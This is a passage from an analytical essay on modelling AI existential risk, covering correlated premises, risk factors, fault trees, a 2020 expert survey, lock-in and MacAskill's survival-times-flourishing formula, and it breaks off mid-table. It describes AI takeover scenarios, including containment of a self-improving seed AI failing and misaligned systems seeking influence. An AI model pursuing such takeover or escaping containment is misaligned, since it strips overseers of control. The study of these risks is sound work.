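Scenarios often have a common cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI companies or countries race each other and neglect safety to stay ahead. With a race, the chances of a takeover, a disaster and a seizure of power are 16%, 8% and 6%. Without one, they are 4%, 2% and 2%. These average to the figures in the table, so the overall total is still 10.5%. But if each scenario is as likely to lead to catastrophe with a race as without one, the total is 16.6% with a race and 4.4% without. Learning that a race has begun should therefore raise all three estimates.

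A race might also make takeovers worse. Suppose 90% of takeovers during a race end in existential catastrophe, compared with 40% of other takeovers. Since four-fifths of takeovers happen during races, the average is 80%. Multiplying this by the 10% chance of a takeover gives a contribution of 8%. A simple average of 90% and 40% would give 65% and a contribution of 6.5%, which is too low because it weights the two kinds of takeover equally. The conditional probability has to describe the worlds in which takeovers happen, where people may be much less careful than in a typical world.

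This mistake can become enormous in a long chain of premises. Carlsmith avoided it by estimating each of his six premises on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. Now suppose that someone instead gives six conditions a 50% chance each and multiplies:

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%.

That would be correct if the conditions were independent. But perhaps the world is equally likely to be careless, in which case each condition has a 90% chance of holding, or careful, in which case each has a 10% chance. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all six hold is

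0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%,

about 17 times higher.

Dependence can also make a catastrophe less likely. A frightening accident early in the chain might lead governments to impose rules that prevent the later steps. But an accident could also destroy trust or weaken the institutions needed to respond, so it isn't obvious whether a correction should raise or lower the probability.

Dependence between events also matters when an argument starts from catastrophe and looks for ways to avoid it. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and Goldstein, starts from the premises that AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful, and that if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. It then classifies "survival stories", each describing a way in which humanity could be saved. Humanity is destroyed only if every story fails, so estimating the probability of destruction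 still requires multiplying probabilities. If four stories each had a 50% chance of failing, and their failures were independent, the chance that all four fail would be about 6%. It would be much higher if the same carelessness could make them all fail together.

### Risk factors

*Existential risk factor*, an encyclopedia-style entry that draws on Ord, defines a risk factor as something that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. A security factor decreases that probability. Racing is a risk factor in the example above because it makes all three scenarios more likely without being one of them. Adding it to the table as a fourth row would count its effects twice, since the other rows already include them.

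A modeller can measure a factor's importance by calculating how much the total would change if the factor were absent. In the example, a treaty that prevented all races would reduce the total from 10.5% to 4.4%. This reduction of 6.1 percentage points, which a table of scenarios alone would not show, is larger than the 2.5 points that human-caused disasters and seizures of power together contribute.

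It can be hard to tell what counts as a risk factor. Ord suggests looking for anything that puts humanity under stress or makes it harder for us to make good decisions, and gives global economic stagnation as an example. A poorer world might well be more violent and less cooperative. But stagnation could also slow the development of dangerous technologies, so some kinds of stagnation might lower the risk.

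The same thing can also be a factor in one case and a scenario in another. Tension between great powers is a risk factor when it makes it harder for them to agree on AI safety. If the tension leads to a nuclear war from which nobody recovers, the war is the scenario. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) doubts that the distinction means much. If Y makes X more likely, then learning that X has happened also makes Y more likely, so probability theory treats them alike. That is right about probability, but causes and effects aren't symmetrical, which matters when deciding where to intervene. Preventing an AI race makes a takeover less likely, but preventing a takeover at the last moment doesn't stop the race that made it more likely.

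Even AI that isn't very advanced can be a risk factor. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that discussions of existential risk should include less powerful systems, including those already in use. For example, an AI system that spreads false information during a pandemic could make the pandemic deadlier without having any of the abilities needed for a takeover.

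Factors are particularly hard to model when several of them cause catastrophe together. On Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions interact until society crosses a critical threshold. Suppose a collapse of trust and a breakdown of the financial system each have a 20% chance of happening, and neither is existential by itself. Assessing them one at a time would give a total contribution of zero. If they are independent, though, both happen in 4% of futures. If 30% of those futures end in irreversible collapse, the pair contributes 1.2%, so the model needs a separate row for the combination.

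### Fault trees, pathways and endpoints

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree, a method that engineers apply to the safety of nuclear power plants. A fault tree starts with the outcome at the top and branches down into the events that could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events of which any one is enough. If the events are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of their probabilities. The probability at an OR gate is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each event doesn't happen.

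Barrett and Baum's tree covers one route to disaster. It begins with a "seed AI" that improves itself, or builds better successors, until it becomes far more intelligent than humans. Six conditions must all hold for this to end in catastrophe:

- It is possible to reach superintelligence in this way.
- People build a seed AI.
- Nobody manages to contain it or its successors.
- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
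- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Lower branches divide these conditions further. For example, people could build a seed AI by inventing a new design or by copying a human brain in software, so an OR gate joins these two events. The tree also includes possible interventions, such as boards that review risky research or funding for safety work. Like a security factor, one intervention can affect many branches.

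Barrett and Baum put no probabilities in the tree, and in some places they don't know which gate to use. For example, it may be enough to make the AI's goals safe either before it starts to improve itself or while it is doing so, or people may have to do both. They label such gates "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each possibility a probability. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of failing, the goals end up unsafe in 9% of cases if one success is enough, and in 51% if both attempts must succeed. Their explanation of containment is ambiguous in the same way. They first say that it fails if people fail to limit the AI's growth *or* fail to contain the resulting superintelligence, then restate this as a case where both failures happen.

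They also assume that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, though they admit this is contestable. Someone who considers permanent loss of control an existential catastrophe could stop after the first three conditions. The remaining three can only lower the probability, so this reader's total could be considerably higher even with the same numbers in the tree.

A more recent model covers more pathways in less depth. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* traces six, each leading from a hazard through an event to a consequence. In the pathway for weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is an AI model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The other five pathways concern cyberattacks, sudden and gradual loss of control, environmental damage and conflict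 between states.

This layout helps people find places to intervene. A company can limit what a model knows about pathogens, and a government can prepare for a pandemic even if the company fails to do so. But adding up the probabilities of the six pathways would not give the probability of an existential catastrophe, because the pathways end in different outcomes. Sudden loss of control ends in extinction, gradual loss of control ends with humans losing their autonomy, and the environmental pathway ends in environmental harm of unspecified size. Someone would also have to estimate how likely each outcome is to ruin humanity's future.

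The paper considers the six pathways separately but acknowledges that they are connected. In one of its examples, an AI race increases tension between countries, and an authoritarian regime then uses AI to attack another country's autonomous weapons. This scenario involves at least two of the pathways, so adding the probabilities of all six would count it more than once.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) starts with three endpoints in which humanity could lose its future: biological extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. An existential catastrophe happens if humanity reaches at least one of them. The endpoints may overlap, since people in a collapsed civilisation could also be powerless.

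The overlap means that nobody can simply add the three probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a civilisation-scale disaster has a 10% chance of leading to extinction, a 20% chance of leading to irreversible collapse and a 30% chance of leading to permanent disempowerment. If the endpoints never coincided, the chance of reaching at least one would be 60%. If extinction and collapse happened only in futures that also involved disempowerment, it would be 30%. Independence would give

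1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 49.6%,

but Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming it, because the endpoints may share causes.

They divide the total into two branches:

P(E) = p × (1 − Q) + P(E without the disaster).

Here E means reaching at least one endpoint, p is the probability of a civilisation-scale disaster involving AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints if such a disaster happens. With invented figures of 15% for p, 60% for Q and 3% for the second branch (reaching an endpoint without such a disaster), the probability of E is 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.03 = 9%.

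The second branch mainly covers gradual disempowerment, in which humans could permanently lose their influence without any disaster. Leaving it out means assuming that this can't happen. The boundary between the branches depends on how bad an event has to be to count as a disaster.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a policy can lower Q while making the world safer. Suppose that 20% of futures contain a disaster and 4% contain one that leads to an endpoint, so Q is 80%. A policy then prevents half of the disasters from which humanity would have recovered and a quarter of the others. Now 11% of futures contain a disaster and 3% contain one that leads to an endpoint, so Q has fallen to about 73%. Anyone judging a policy should therefore compare the total probabilities of a disaster and of an endpoint, since a conditional probability like Q can change merely because the mix of disasters has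 changed.

These three structures help people see which probabilities they would have to estimate and how to combine them, but none of the structures comes with those estimates.

### How researchers divide the risk

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) describe the best-known attempt to assign probabilities to the scenarios. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 (56%) replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely it was that each of five scenarios was responsible, with a sixth option for anything else.

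Three of the five scenarios were kinds of takeover. In one, a single AI system rapidly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, developers accidentally train many systems to seek influence, and humans die out or lose all control. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence. The other two scenarios were a war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse of AI.

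| Cause | Average share of AI-caused existential catastrophes |
|---|---|
| AI takeover (three scenarios) | About 49% |
| War and misuse | 26% |
| Other scenarios | 25% |

These shares describe how a catastrophe would come about, not how likely one is. A person who accepted them and put the total probability at 10% would assign 4.9% to takeover, 2.6% to war and misuse, and 2.5% to everything else. Someone who put the total at 1% could accept the same shares.

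The result also depends on the type of average. The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for the "other" option. Medians don't have to add up to 100%, and these total at most 82.5%. Martin's figure of about 40% for war, misuse and other causes seems to come from the medians of this same survey, although he dates it to 2019. With the averages in the table, the corresponding share is 51%.

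The averages hide a great deal of disagreement. Every scenario had at least one respondent who considered it at least 70% likely, while 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Respondents also had little confidence in their own answers. Takeover received 49% of the total, but the survey provides little reason to prefer that figure to 35% or 65%.

Clarke and colleagues tried to prevent double counting by telling respondents to count the third takeover scenario only where the first two didn't occur, and to exclude from misuse any case caused by a war that AI had brought about. They acknowledge that the scenarios still overlap. Clarke told a reader who wanted to use the results to set research priorities that better cooperation would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. The shares therefore can't show how much good any one kind of work would do.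 Some of the scenarios that respondents described under "other" were also variations on the takeover scenarios, so takeover's share may be higher than 49%.

Pre-emption may also have affected the answers. 69% of respondents said they now thought the first scenario, the rapid takeover by one system, was less likely than when they entered the field. Clarke and colleagues note that these people may have come to expect something else to happen first. Their lower estimates are therefore weak evidence that they find the scenario itself less plausible.

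The survey's question covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. A commenter on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war that a safe, advanced AI would have prevented if people had built one in time. One of the organisers confirmed that they had meant to include such cases, but said it was unclear whether respondents had understood this.

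The survey is also more than six years old, and its respondents had not seen today's AI agents. Christiano's 2023 estimates provide a newer breakdown, but only from one person. He attributed 22 of his 46 percentage points, or 48%, to AI takeover, which is close to the survey's share.

Larger surveys of AI researchers since then don't establish how much of the existential risk comes from each scenario. AI Impacts lists expert opinion on extinction as evidence that doesn't point to any specific scenario. Researchers in its latest survey were more concerned about misuse than about badly set goals, but people can worry more about a danger because they think it is more likely to occur, even if it is much less likely to be existential when it does. In the invented example at the start of this section, human-caused disasters are half as likely as takeovers but cause only a sixteenth as many existential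 catastrophes.

The July 2026 essay from Windows on Theory challenges dividing the risk between separate scenarios. Its author guesses that if the arrival of very advanced AI goes badly, the most likely reason will be a "hot mess", a combination of problems with no single cause. He compares this to the First World War, which no country intended to become a four-year global conflict.

In his example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the building of data centres. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic, and the US government restricts the newest models to laboratories and national security. China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

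A model that assigned this future to whichever scenario came first would count it as a war or a human-caused disaster, which is accurate but leaves out most of the explanation. The essay is one person's guess and gives no percentages, so it doesn't overturn the survey, but it suggests that modellers should ask about combinations directly. If they estimate each scenario assuming the rest of the world is working normally, they will underestimate the probability that several things go wrong at once.

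## Scenarios that change the quality of the future

In the invented example with three scenarios, 10.5% of futures end in an existential catastrophe. The other 89.5% can still range from a dull, permanent autocracy to a civilisation far better than ours, and the probability of catastrophe does not indicate which of these to expect. A model therefore needs a second final outcome, the long-run trajectory, to measure how good those futures are.

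### Trajectory changes

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argued that the general course of our descendants' development over millions of years or longer matters most. He distinguished several ways of doing good. Curing a child's blindness helps that child, and it may also speed up development if the child grows up to make the economy grow slightly faster. A "trajectory change" alters where development leads as well as how soon it gets there.

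Beckstead illustrates the difference with the light bulb and the United States Constitution. Without Thomas Edison, somebody else would have invented the light bulb a little later. The Constitution could easily have been different, and it is hard to amend, so decisions that a few men made in the eighteenth century still affect American policy.

Beckstead counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change. *Past and future trajectory changes* uses the term more narrowly, for changes that improve the long-term future in ways other than preventing such a catastrophe. These changes must also last an extremely long time, matter morally, and be ones that would not have happened anyway. This narrower sense corresponds to the long-run trajectory as a final outcome.

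### Humanity's value as a curve

In *shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws a graph with time along the bottom and the value of humanity at each moment on the vertical axis. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future:

total value = average value per year × number of years.

The vertical axis could show happiness minus suffering, or include things such as art and the natural world. But we must be able to say when each piece of value occurs and add the pieces up. This requirement excludes some theories, such as one that judges the future by the average well-being of everyone who will ever live. Ord also gives later value the same weight as earlier value, unlike the planner with a 3% discount rate in Growiec and Prettner's model.

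He then works out how much value different changes to the curve would add. In the table, "now", "end" and "average" are the present, final and average values per year, and T is the length of humanity's future in years. The last column uses an invented future of a million years, with now = 1, average = 10 and end = 12, so the total value is 10 million.

| Change | Added value | In the example |
|---|---|---|
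| Advancement: everything happens d years earlier, but the end date stays fixed | (end − now) × d | +11 for one year |
| Advancement, and the end comes d years earlier too | −now × d | −1 for one year |
| Speed-up: progress is permanently s times as fast, but the end date stays fixed | (end − average) × (1 − 1/s) × T | About +19,800 for a 1% speed-up |
| Speed-up, and the end comes sooner too | −average × (1 − 1/s) × T | About −99,000 for a 1% speed-up |
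| Gain: every year is better by a fixed amount g | g × T | +100,000 if g is 0.1 |
| Enhancement: every year is better by a factor f | (f − 1) × average × T | +100,000 for a 1% enhancement |

Advancing progress by a year means skipping a year at today's level. If the end date is fixed, perhaps because the Sun will burn out, humanity gains an extra year at the final level. If humanity will end through a technology of its own making, a general advance makes that technology arrive a year sooner too, so humanity loses a year. So the long-run case for hastening AI depends partly on what might end humanity's future. Ord adds that the answer could change if advancing progress also skipped a year's worth of risk.

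An existential catastrophe ends the curve or flattens it close to zero. Raising the chance of avoiding one from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81 ÷ 80, or 1.0125, as much as a 1.25% enhancement would. A one-year advancement is worth far less. In the example, it adds 11 units to a total of 10 million, about as much as improving the chance of survival by one part in a million.

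It is hard to find an enhancement that wouldn't have happened anyway. A scientific discovery usually just brings forward what somebody else would have found later. Ord thinks the agricultural revolution was probably an advancement rather than a speed-up, because farming began independently in at least five places. The phonetic alphabet, which people invented only once, is a better candidate for a speed-up. Preventing an existential catastrophe meets this condition more easily, because such a catastrophe is irreversible by definition. Ord suggests that other changes could meet it if they happened shortly before a lock-in. For example, if humanity's values were about to become fixed, improving them first would affect everything that followed.

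### How a trajectory could become fixed

Ord treats a change as lasting if it continues for at least a tenth of humanity's future. In a future of a million years, that is 100,000 years. A regime with the same chance of collapse every year would need that chance to be below about 1 in 144,000 to have a better than even chance of lasting that long. No human institution has lasted anywhere near 100,000 years.

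In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make such stability technically feasible. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think institutions built from such systems could pursue almost any set of values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

The institution would first have to preserve its founders' values. A written constitution is short, and later generations have to guess how it applies to situations its writers never imagined. With AGI, the founders could store an entire mind that understood what they wanted and could judge new cases. Digital error correction would prevent copying mistakes even over billions of years, and if copies were kept in many places, some would survive any local accident.

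The AI systems carrying out these values might change their goals as they learned. To prevent this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind for each important decision. It could also explain the situation to several copies in different ways and let them debate it, or take a majority vote among many systems to cancel out random changes. A very cautious institution might forbid any philosophical inquiry that could alter its values. It could even stop technological progress, but if it did so too early, it might not leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable.

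Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies and natural disasters. If it had no military or economic rival, it could build enough loyal AI systems to watch everyone else and stop them from making powerful weapons or escaping into space. Energy sources that don't need sunlight would let it survive the years of darkness after an asteroid strike or a huge volcanic eruption. It could still run out of usable resources, or be destroyed by an alien civilisation or a physical event affecting the whole universe.

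Lock-in of this kind would require developers to learn how to give AI systems the goals they intend. Most of the world's economic and military powers would also have to agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. If developers kept building more capable systems without solving the alignment problem, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect misaligned AI to end up in charge instead. They claim only that lock-in is feasible and say little about how likely it is. They think it might take less effort than their account suggests, for example if people stopped dying and there were no new technologies left to discover.

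William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, considers a wider range of mechanisms. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists six: institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power, widespread settlement of space, the first immortal beings, widespread design of new beings, and the ability to modify oneself in lasting ways. Immortality could matter because values often change when one generation replaces another, and because an immortal ruler would have no successor to reverse his decisions.

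Settling space could make the division of resources permanent, even without a world government. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that a group holding a star system could probably defend it against a much richer attacker, because targets are hard to hit from light years away and the defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Each group might then keep its first territory indefinitely, along with its values and form of government. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could claim resources elsewhere in the solar system. These might give it a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight, enough to outgrow its rivals permanently without fighting them.

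A temporary advantage could also become permanent in stages. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical dictator who is secure for only ten years but uses that time to find ways to stay in power for another twenty. If AGI arrives during those twenty years, he can use it to make his rule permanent. A coup that succeeds before the technology for lock-in exists could therefore decide who gets to use that technology.

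In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, or how widely possible futures differ in value, will fall by about a third this century. He therefore expects events this century to determine a substantial part of how good the future will be. He attributes most of the fall to things other than the risk of extinction or of AI disempowering humanity. He isn't confident that such events will occur.

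### Whether earlier failures are good evidence

All past attempts to create a permanent political order have failed. Rulers died, foreign armies invaded and new technologies upset the societies that the founders had planned for. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the term "persistence skepticism" for the view that every event short of the extinction of the civilisation humans began will eventually stop mattering.

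Those who think lock-in is possible reply that each of these causes of failure could disappear. AI systems need not age, a world government would have no foreign enemies, and there may eventually be no important technologies left to invent. The historical record is therefore weaker evidence about institutions run by AI than about human ones.

But nobody has shown that AI systems can keep the same goals through even a century of new experience. *AGI and Lock-in* also concedes that very few people might choose to create an institution they couldn't alter if they changed their minds. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, admitted in *Weak point in “most important century”* that his case for lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and lacked a detailed technical report. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since supplied much of the missing detail, but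 their argument is still about AI systems that don't exist yet.

Lock-in for millions of years seems possible, and the failures of past empires don't refute it. It is much easier to believe that decisions about AI will affect the next few centuries. But if the future lasts a million years, those effects would barely change the area under Ord's curve unless those centuries ended in a lock-in.

*Beyond Existential Risk* points out that persistence scepticism also undermines the special importance of preventing an AI takeover. If only the end of the civilisation humans began has permanent effects, a takeover might have none, because the AI systems could carry on that civilisation even if they killed every human. A sceptic who thinks that every dictatorship eventually falls but that an AI takeover would be permanent needs to explain why AI systems could hold power permanently when people using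 those systems could not.

### Sorting scenarios by outcome

In a risk model, a scenario belongs under existential catastrophe if it makes futures of little or no value more likely, and under long-run trajectory if it changes the value of the futures that remain. Many scenarios meet both conditions.

*Beyond Existential Risk* provides a formula for separating these effects. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, and count a catastrophe as zero. If some action changes P₀ to P₁ and K₀ to K₁, the expected value of the future changes by

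(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The part before the plus sign comes from the changed chance of catastrophe, and the part after it comes from the changed trajectory.

For example, suppose there is a 1% chance that terrorists with advanced biological weapons will kill everyone this century. A strong world government would remove this risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making every later period of civilisation 5% less valuable. With K₀ set at 100, the change is

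(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4.

Creating the government eliminates the risk of extinction but makes the future worse in expectation. An adviser who considered only existential catastrophe would recommend creating the government.

The same test classifies lock-ins by how they change the expected value of the future. Suppose the future is worth 70 in expectation, immediate extinction is worth 0, and Greaves's formula defines an existential catastrophe. A good lock-in worth 90, such as one that permanently protects people's freedom to live as they choose, improves the trajectory. A mediocre one worth 40 removes 43% of the expected value, which is below the lower threshold of 50%, so it worsens the trajectory without being a catastrophe. A terrible one worth 3 removes 96% and is an existential catastrophe at either threshold.

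A lock-in worth 20 removes 71%, which falls between the two thresholds, like the loss under the milder dictatorship. The modeller's choice of threshold determines whether it counts as a catastrophe or a trajectory change.

The test also needs care with futures worse than extinction. A permanent regime that tortures most of its subjects is an existential catastrophe, but giving it a value of zero would greatly understate how bad it is. A modeller who thinks such futures are likely enough to matter should give them their own negative value.

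### The AI Transition Model

One published model, the AI Transition Model, uses these two outcomes. Longterm Wiki's *Ultimate Scenarios* describes the model's middle layer, and its *Ultimate Outcomes* describes the final layer. Neither page names a publisher, and parts of the site are machine-written, so the pages are useful only as a description of the model's structure. In the model, background factors such as misalignment and misuse contribute to three kinds of scenario, which lead to the final outcomes as follows.

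| Scenario | Leads to existential catastrophe? | Affects the long-run trajectory? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Yes | Yes |
| Human-caused disaster | Yes | No |
| Lock-in | No | Yes |

The model's treatment of takeover passes the sorting test, because some takeovers would ruin the future and others would only make it worse. How much the link to the trajectory matters depends on what share of takeovers are not catastrophes. That share is only 5% on Carlsmith's estimates, but someone more optimistic about AI successors would put it much higher.

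The model also matches Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis to rapid takeover and her accumulative hypothesis to gradual takeover. The second match is poor because the smaller disruptions she describes can make a society collapse without AI systems ever gaining control of it.

A human-caused disaster should also have a link to the trajectory, because the survivors might rebuild a civilisation that is permanently less free. Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of happening, 10% of disasters are existential catastrophes, and the others permanently reduce the value of the future from 70 to 60. The existential catastrophes reduce expected value by 0.005 × 70 = 0.35 points, and the other disasters reduce it by 0.045 × 10 = 0.45. With these invented figures, leaving out the link would miss more than half of the total loss. The omission would matter little if survivors nearly always recovered completely.

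The model's treatment of lock-in is its most doubtful part. Longterm Wiki calls lock-in symmetric because it could entrench either good or bad values, and so connects it only to the trajectory. Its example of a "safe dystopia" is authoritarian lock-in, which it says involves no catastrophe. But Bostrom, Ord and Greaves would all call such a dystopia an existential catastrophe if it were permanent and bad enough.

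The model seems to separate the two outcomes partly by time. Existential catastrophe is linked mainly to the transition to advanced AI, and the long-run trajectory to what comes afterwards. That could explain why a dictatorship that does most of its damage after the transition appears under the trajectory, although extinction also does most of its damage later and is still classed as a catastrophe.

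The choice changes both of the model's results. Suppose 10% of futures end in extinction, worth 0, and another 10% in a terrible lock-in, worth 3. The rest are split equally between mediocre futures worth 40 and good ones worth 90. If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 10% and the expected value of the other futures is about 58. If the terrible lock-in counts too, the same beliefs give a 20% probability of catastrophe and an expected value of 65 for the remaining futures.

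A lock-in can also make a catastrophe less likely. The strong world government in the earlier example removes the danger of extinction from terrorism, and *AGI and Lock-in* mentions that a stable institution might enforce a permanent ban on weapons of mass destruction. A corrected version of the model would therefore connect every scenario to both outcomes and allow lock-in to either raise or lower the risk of catastrophe.

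### When missing an improvement is a catastrophe

The sorting test compares a scenario with what people could otherwise expect, so a future can count as a catastrophe because of what it rules out. Greaves explores this using Cotton-Barratt and Ord's term "existential eucatastrophe", the opposite of an existential catastrophe. Greaves defines a eucatastrophe as an event that increases the expected value of humanity's future by an amount comparable to or greater than its existing value. Past examples might include the origin of life and the industrial revolution, and future ones might include settling space successfully or developing "friendly" advanced AI.

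Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity will develop advanced AI that makes the future worth 195. Otherwise, life continues much as it is now and the future is worth 5. The expected value is

0.5 × 195 + 0.5 × 5 = 100.

Success would add 95 points, making it a eucatastrophe. Permanent failure would remove 95 points, which counts as an existential catastrophe even with a threshold of 90%, although no one would have to die or lose any freedom. Making success more likely here both reduces existential risk and increases what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call "existential hope".

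Greaves shows that success can add a lot of value without failure being a catastrophe, and vice versa. If success were already 99% likely, the future's expected value would be about 193. Succeeding would add very little, but failing would be a catastrophe. If success had only a 1% chance, the expected value would be 6.9. Success would then multiply it about 28 times, while failure would reduce it by only 28%, too little to be a catastrophe at either threshold. If success were worth even more, failure could be a catastrophe even at these odds, as in the example of settling the galaxy.

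Failing to achieve something good may also not be an event. Greaves notes that founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is naturally an event, while never founding one is not. People could therefore call space settlement a eucatastrophe without calling its absence a catastrophe. But an event that made settlement far less likely, such as an unbreakable treaty, could still be an existential catastrophe.

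Whether a mediocre lock-in counts as a catastrophe therefore depends on how good the alternatives are. The one worth 40 was not a catastrophe when humanity's prospects were worth 70. If they were worth 100, the same lock-in would remove 60% of the expected value and count as a catastrophe at the 50% threshold. Two people could agree about what life would be like under a permanent AI-enforced constitution and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe, because one of them expected the alternatives to be better.

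## How the two outcomes fit together

A model that reports both final outcomes needs to combine them into one estimate of how good the future is likely to be. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, calls them Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving (S) is the probability that nothing happens this century to lock humanity into a nearly worthless future. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity survives in this sense, as a share of the value of the best future it could feasibly reach. The expected value of the future is then roughly S × F.

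### Deriving the formula

MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, starts from the definition of expected value. If V is the value of everything after 2100, then

E(V) = P(survival) × E(V given survival) + P(failure) × E(V given failure).

Failure means a future worth about zero, so everything after the plus sign drops out. But humanity could survive this century and be ruined in a later one. Let L be the chance that, having survived this century, it also survives a much longer period, such as the next billion years. MacAskill assumes that nearly all the value at stake is in the distant future, so a civilisation that reaches 2100 and is ruined soon afterwards is also worth about zero in comparison. That leaves

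E(V) ≈ S × L × F,

where F now assumes survival in both periods. He also assumes that nothing we do today changes L. Multiplying the value of every option by the same number doesn't change which option is best, so L can be left out when comparing them.

MacAskill illustrates the formula with an S of 80% and an F of 10%, which he says are close to his own views. The future is then worth 8% of the best feasible one. Raising S by one percentage point gives 0.81 × 0.10 = 8.1%, a gain of 0.1 points. Raising F by one point gives 0.80 × 0.11 = 8.8%, a gain of 0.8 points, eight times as much. In general, a one-point gain in F is worth S ÷ F times as much as a one-point gain in S.

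The gap is even larger if we compare solving each problem completely. Removing all existential risk this century adds (1 − S) × F, and raising F to 100% adds S × (1 − F). The table gives both as shares of the best feasible future, for the range of estimates MacAskill considers reasonable.

| S | F | Value of one point of F ÷ value of one point of S | Gain from removing all existential risk | Gain from raising F to 100% | Ratio of the two gains |
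|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

With the figures in the second row, raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

These ratios compare the sizes of the two problems but don't measure how much progress anyone can make on them. MacAskill guesses that work on F is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on S, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel out. He thinks that if the case for working on F fails, it is probably because progress is too hard. A single government can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, while rules about the rights of AI systems or the ownership of other star systems may need the consent of many countries. But he says that preventing AI takeover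 also looked hopeless a decade ago, before people built a research field around it.

The ratios also depend on how good the best feasible future is. If it turned out to be ten times better than anyone had thought and nothing else changed, F would fall from 10% to 1%. A point of F would then be worth 80 times as much as a point of S, up from 8 times. But each point of F would also represent an improvement ten times as large, which would presumably be much harder to achieve.

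### A stricter threshold

MacAskill defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of a person's probability distribution, so the person expects only one future in ten thousand to be better. He gives it a value of 100% and counts a future as nearly worthless if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. He needs a margin because a future under misaligned AI is very unlikely to be worth exactly zero, so without one, almost all work against AI takeover would count as raising F.

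MacAskill's threshold is usually much stricter than Greaves's α, the fraction of expected value that an event must remove to count as an existential catastrophe. If S is 80% and F is 10%, humanity's prospects are worth 8% of the best feasible future. An event is then a catastrophe if it leaves less than 4% when α is 50%, or less than 0.8% when α is 90%. MacAskill's threshold is 0.1%, so an event would have to remove almost 99% of the expected value to reach it. An AI takeover that left a future worth 0.5% would be an existential catastrophe on Greaves's definition at either value of α, but on MacAskill's definition humanity would have survived.

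The difference disappears if F is low enough. With S at 99% and F at 1%, humanity's prospects are worth 0.99%. A fall to 0.1% removes about 90% of that, so MacAskill's threshold matches an α of 90%. If F were lower still, his threshold would be the looser of the two.

People with different moral views can also place the same future on opposite sides of the threshold. *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that roughly 10²² star systems are within our reach. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, Cremer and Kemp's billion peaceful years on one planet would score far below 0.1% and count as a failure to survive. If value has an upper limit and one flourishing planet comes close to it, the same future might score nearly 100%.

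### Moving futures across the line

MacAskill acknowledges that his definition can be unintuitive, because some AI takeovers and human coups lower S while others lower F. He considered separating futures that humans control from those they don't, but decided against it because the boundary is blurry and a future without human control need not be worthless.

The invented example with three scenarios shows what happens when a modeller moves the line. It had a 10.5% probability of existential catastrophe, including 2% for permanent dictatorships, so S was 0.895. Suppose the other futures are worth 20% of the best feasible future on average, and each dictatorship is worth 0.5%. The dictatorships are catastrophes on Greaves's definition with α at 90%. On MacAskill's they are not, so S rises to 0.915 and F becomes

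(0.895 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.005) ÷ 0.915 ≈ 0.196.

| | Dictatorships count as catastrophes | Dictatorships count as survival |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.895 | 0.915 |
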